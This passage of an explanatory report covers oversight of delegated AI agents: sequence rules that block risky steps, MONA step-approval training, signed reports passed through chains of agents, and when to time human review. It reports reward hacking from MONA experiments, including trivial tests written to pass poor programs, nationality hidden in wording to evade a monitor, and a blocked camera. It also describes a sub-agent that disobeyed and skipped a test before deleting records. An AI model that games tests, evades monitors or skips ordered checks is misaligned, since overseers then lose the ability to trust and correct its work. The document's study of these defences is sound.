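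One of their sample rules requires human approval before a high-risk agent acts on the outside world. It returns 1 if s* is such an action and P contains no approval, and 0 otherwise. As written, the rule is too easy to satisfy, since any approval earlier in the sequence counts, including one for something else. A stricter rule for the duplicate accounts would be:

- π = 1 if s* runs a script that deletes customer records, unless P or Σ shows a test run of the same script followed by a human's approval of the test's results
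- π = 0 otherwise

The table compares this rule with two weaker ones. The manager approved the script before the sub-agent existed, so the comparison assumes that approvals given to one agent appear in the shared record.

| Sequence | Permission check | Any earlier approval | Test, then approval of its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, real run (what happened) | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
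| Approval, test, real run (what the first agent ordered) | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Test, approval, real run | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The middle row shows a fault in the first agent's own plan, which had the manager approve the script before there were any test results to read. The sub-agent's disobedience is the more obvious failure, but the order of the steps would have made the manager's approval much less useful even if the sub-agent had obeyed.

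A rule of this kind blocks a step only if software checks the rule before the step runs. If a company receives only the logs from an outside firm's agent, the company can use the rule to detect a violation but not to prevent it. The software must also check what a script does, not only the name of the tool that runs it.

The main weakness of sequence rules is that somebody has to write each one beforehand. An engineer who knows that deletions go wrong can require a test. But a rule to prevent the 40 emails would have had to mention the nightly job, which nobody in the delegation chain knew about. Sequence rules therefore miss combinations that nobody has imagined, some of which an outcome check can catch.

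Combining many rules raises another problem. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that a step breaks at least one rule as

1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Two rules that each return 0.5 give a combined score of 0.75, which is correct only if the two violations are independent. If both rules respond to the same warning sign, the true chance could be as low as 0.5, and the software would stop more work than it should. A system that blocked every task would prevent all violations but be useless, so Kaptein and colleagues propose getting as much useful work as possible out of the agents while keeping expected violations within a fixed limit. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it is not known how many harmful combinations such rules would catch in practice.

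### Rewarding steps or results in training

Developers face a similar choice when they train an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They can reward the final result or each step that an overseer approves. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tested the second option.

In situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

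r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a strategy that its designers would not want and that needs at least two steps to work. This is the training counterpart of the problem in which acceptable steps add up to a bad result. Farquhar and colleagues built three settings in which such hacking could occur.

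| Setting | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor programs that passed them | Wrote programs that did better on hidden tests |
| Remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide from the new text | Hid the nationality in the wording and used it | Decided without using nationality |
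| Push one box into a hole in a grid while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan setting, the correct answer matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their finances only 70% of the time, so using nationality increased the agent's reward. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent trained in the ordinary way rarely triggered the monitor, but it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its later decision matched that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, that agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

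Both methods received the same feedback in each comparison between language models, so this is good evidence that the difference came from what the training optimised. The settings were small, though. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

The benefit is easily lost. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of the loan summary with a seemingly more objective measure. A fixed model made the loan decision from the summary, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the wording. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks good to the overseer, because scoring the step by its results rewards hidden strategies again.

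Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera setting. In the original work's data, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases. MONA led to none and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model that predicted which actions to approve. The best version still showed no reward hacking but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have learned too little to do either the task or the hack. The result therefore does not establish that learned approval is safe.

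Google DeepMind's safety team still sees MONA's main benefit as removing the incentive for multi-step hacks, including hacks an overseer could not detect. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) presents MONA as an alternative to strengthening the overseer, but reports no new test.

The choice of what to oversee could affect whether a sub-agent skips tests. Suppose its training rewarded only a clean database and a quick finish. If nearly every script in training was correct, testing would usually add time without improving the result, and the agent would learn to skip it. Rewarding results would teach the agent to test if enough scripts were faulty and the penalty for failure was large enough. Rewarding approved steps would teach it to test even without faulty scripts, provided the overseer valued testing.

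Step-based training also has drawbacks. It does not help when a single bad step wins approval, such as hard-coding the expected answers into a program. The agent also cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer does not see its value. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. They advise making a step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. The same advice suits a company deciding how much work to put into one approval request.

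A company still has reason to monitor outcomes once an agent is at work. It can learn from the 40 complaints that a database rule is missing. Training the agent to produce fewer complaints is different, because the agent might also achieve that by making mistakes harder to notice.

### Oversight through intermediaries

In a long delegation chain, the person at the top often cannot watch the agent at the bottom. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no agreement with C, and B may not want to reveal who its suppliers are. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C, write a report on C's work, sign it cryptographically and pass it up to A. A then oversees B's ability to monitor C, and could rely on a third party that has certified B's monitoring.

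A signature does not prove that a report is true or complete. The sub-agent in the example could have truthfully reported that the script had finished and deleted 1,200 accounts. The first agent could then have signed a summary and sent it to the manager, who would have learned nothing about the missing test. To be useful, the report would need a required field for the test's results, so that an empty field would be a warning.

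Reports also become less reliable as they pass through more links in a chain. If each link passes on an accurate account 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all n links are accurate is 0.95ⁿ.

| Links | Chance that every link is accurate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

For five links to reach 95% together, each would have to be accurate about 99% of the time.

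Independence is a strong assumption. The chain would be 95% reliable if all five links failed on exactly the same jobs, and 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% reliable if no two ever failed on the same job. Agents that run on the same model probably share some weaknesses, so 77% may be somewhat low for a chain of them.

A backup reviewer helps a company less if it shares the first reviewer's weaknesses. Two independent reviewers who each miss 5% of faults will both miss only 0.25% of them, but two copies of the same model with the same blind spot could both miss the full 5%.

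Checking the data directly avoids this problem. Tomašev and colleagues note that a delegator can infer progress from changes in a shared database without asking the agent that made them. The manager could have compared the customer list before and after the deletion, however many agents were in between. When an outside firm holds the data, the manager cannot make this comparison and depends on reports.

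### Where to put the check

A check is useful only if it happens when the reviewer can still prevent an action's effect and has enough information to judge it. A reviewer who can stop a script but cannot tell a good one from a bad one has to approve everything, refuse everything or guess.

| Moment | What a reviewer could learn | What a reviewer could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The manager assigns the task | Its purpose | The deletion and the emails |
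| The manager approves the script | How the script works | The deletion and the emails |
| A test run has finished | Which 1,200 accounts it would delete | The deletion and the emails |
| The real run has finished | Which customers have no account left | The emails |
| The nightly job is about to send | That 40 customers have disappeared in one day | The emails |
| Customers complain | What happened to them | Neither |

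Reviewers learn more as the work proceeds, but they can prevent less. The best time to start a review is usually as late as possible while still leaving time to finish it and prevent the effect. For the deletion, that is between the test run and the real run. For the emails, it is shortly before midnight. One approval cannot suit both the deletion and the emails equally well, because they have different deadlines.

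The reviewer also needs the right evidence in a manageable form. A manager given a list of 1,200 accounts may approve it without reading it, but could instead check a random sample against billing records. A sample of 50 accounts would have about an 82% chance of including at least one of the 40 mistakes, and a sample of 100 would have about a 97% chance. One mistake would be reason enough to stop the run and examine the query. Sampling works here because one account in 30 was wrong, but it would probably miss a single wrong account among the 1,200.

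When many agents need decisions at once, their requests compete for the same people's attention. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, includes a human review queue that accounts for how long each action stays reversible. A company could then review the customer list before midnight and leave a draft report until morning. The framework also sorts rules by where in the agent loop software can enforce them, which matters because a reviewer's decision has no effect unless the system can act on it.

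Some actions take effect before anyone can judge them, such as a trade that an agent completes within a second. The company can either set rules in advance for which trades the agent may make or hold each trade long enough for someone to review it.
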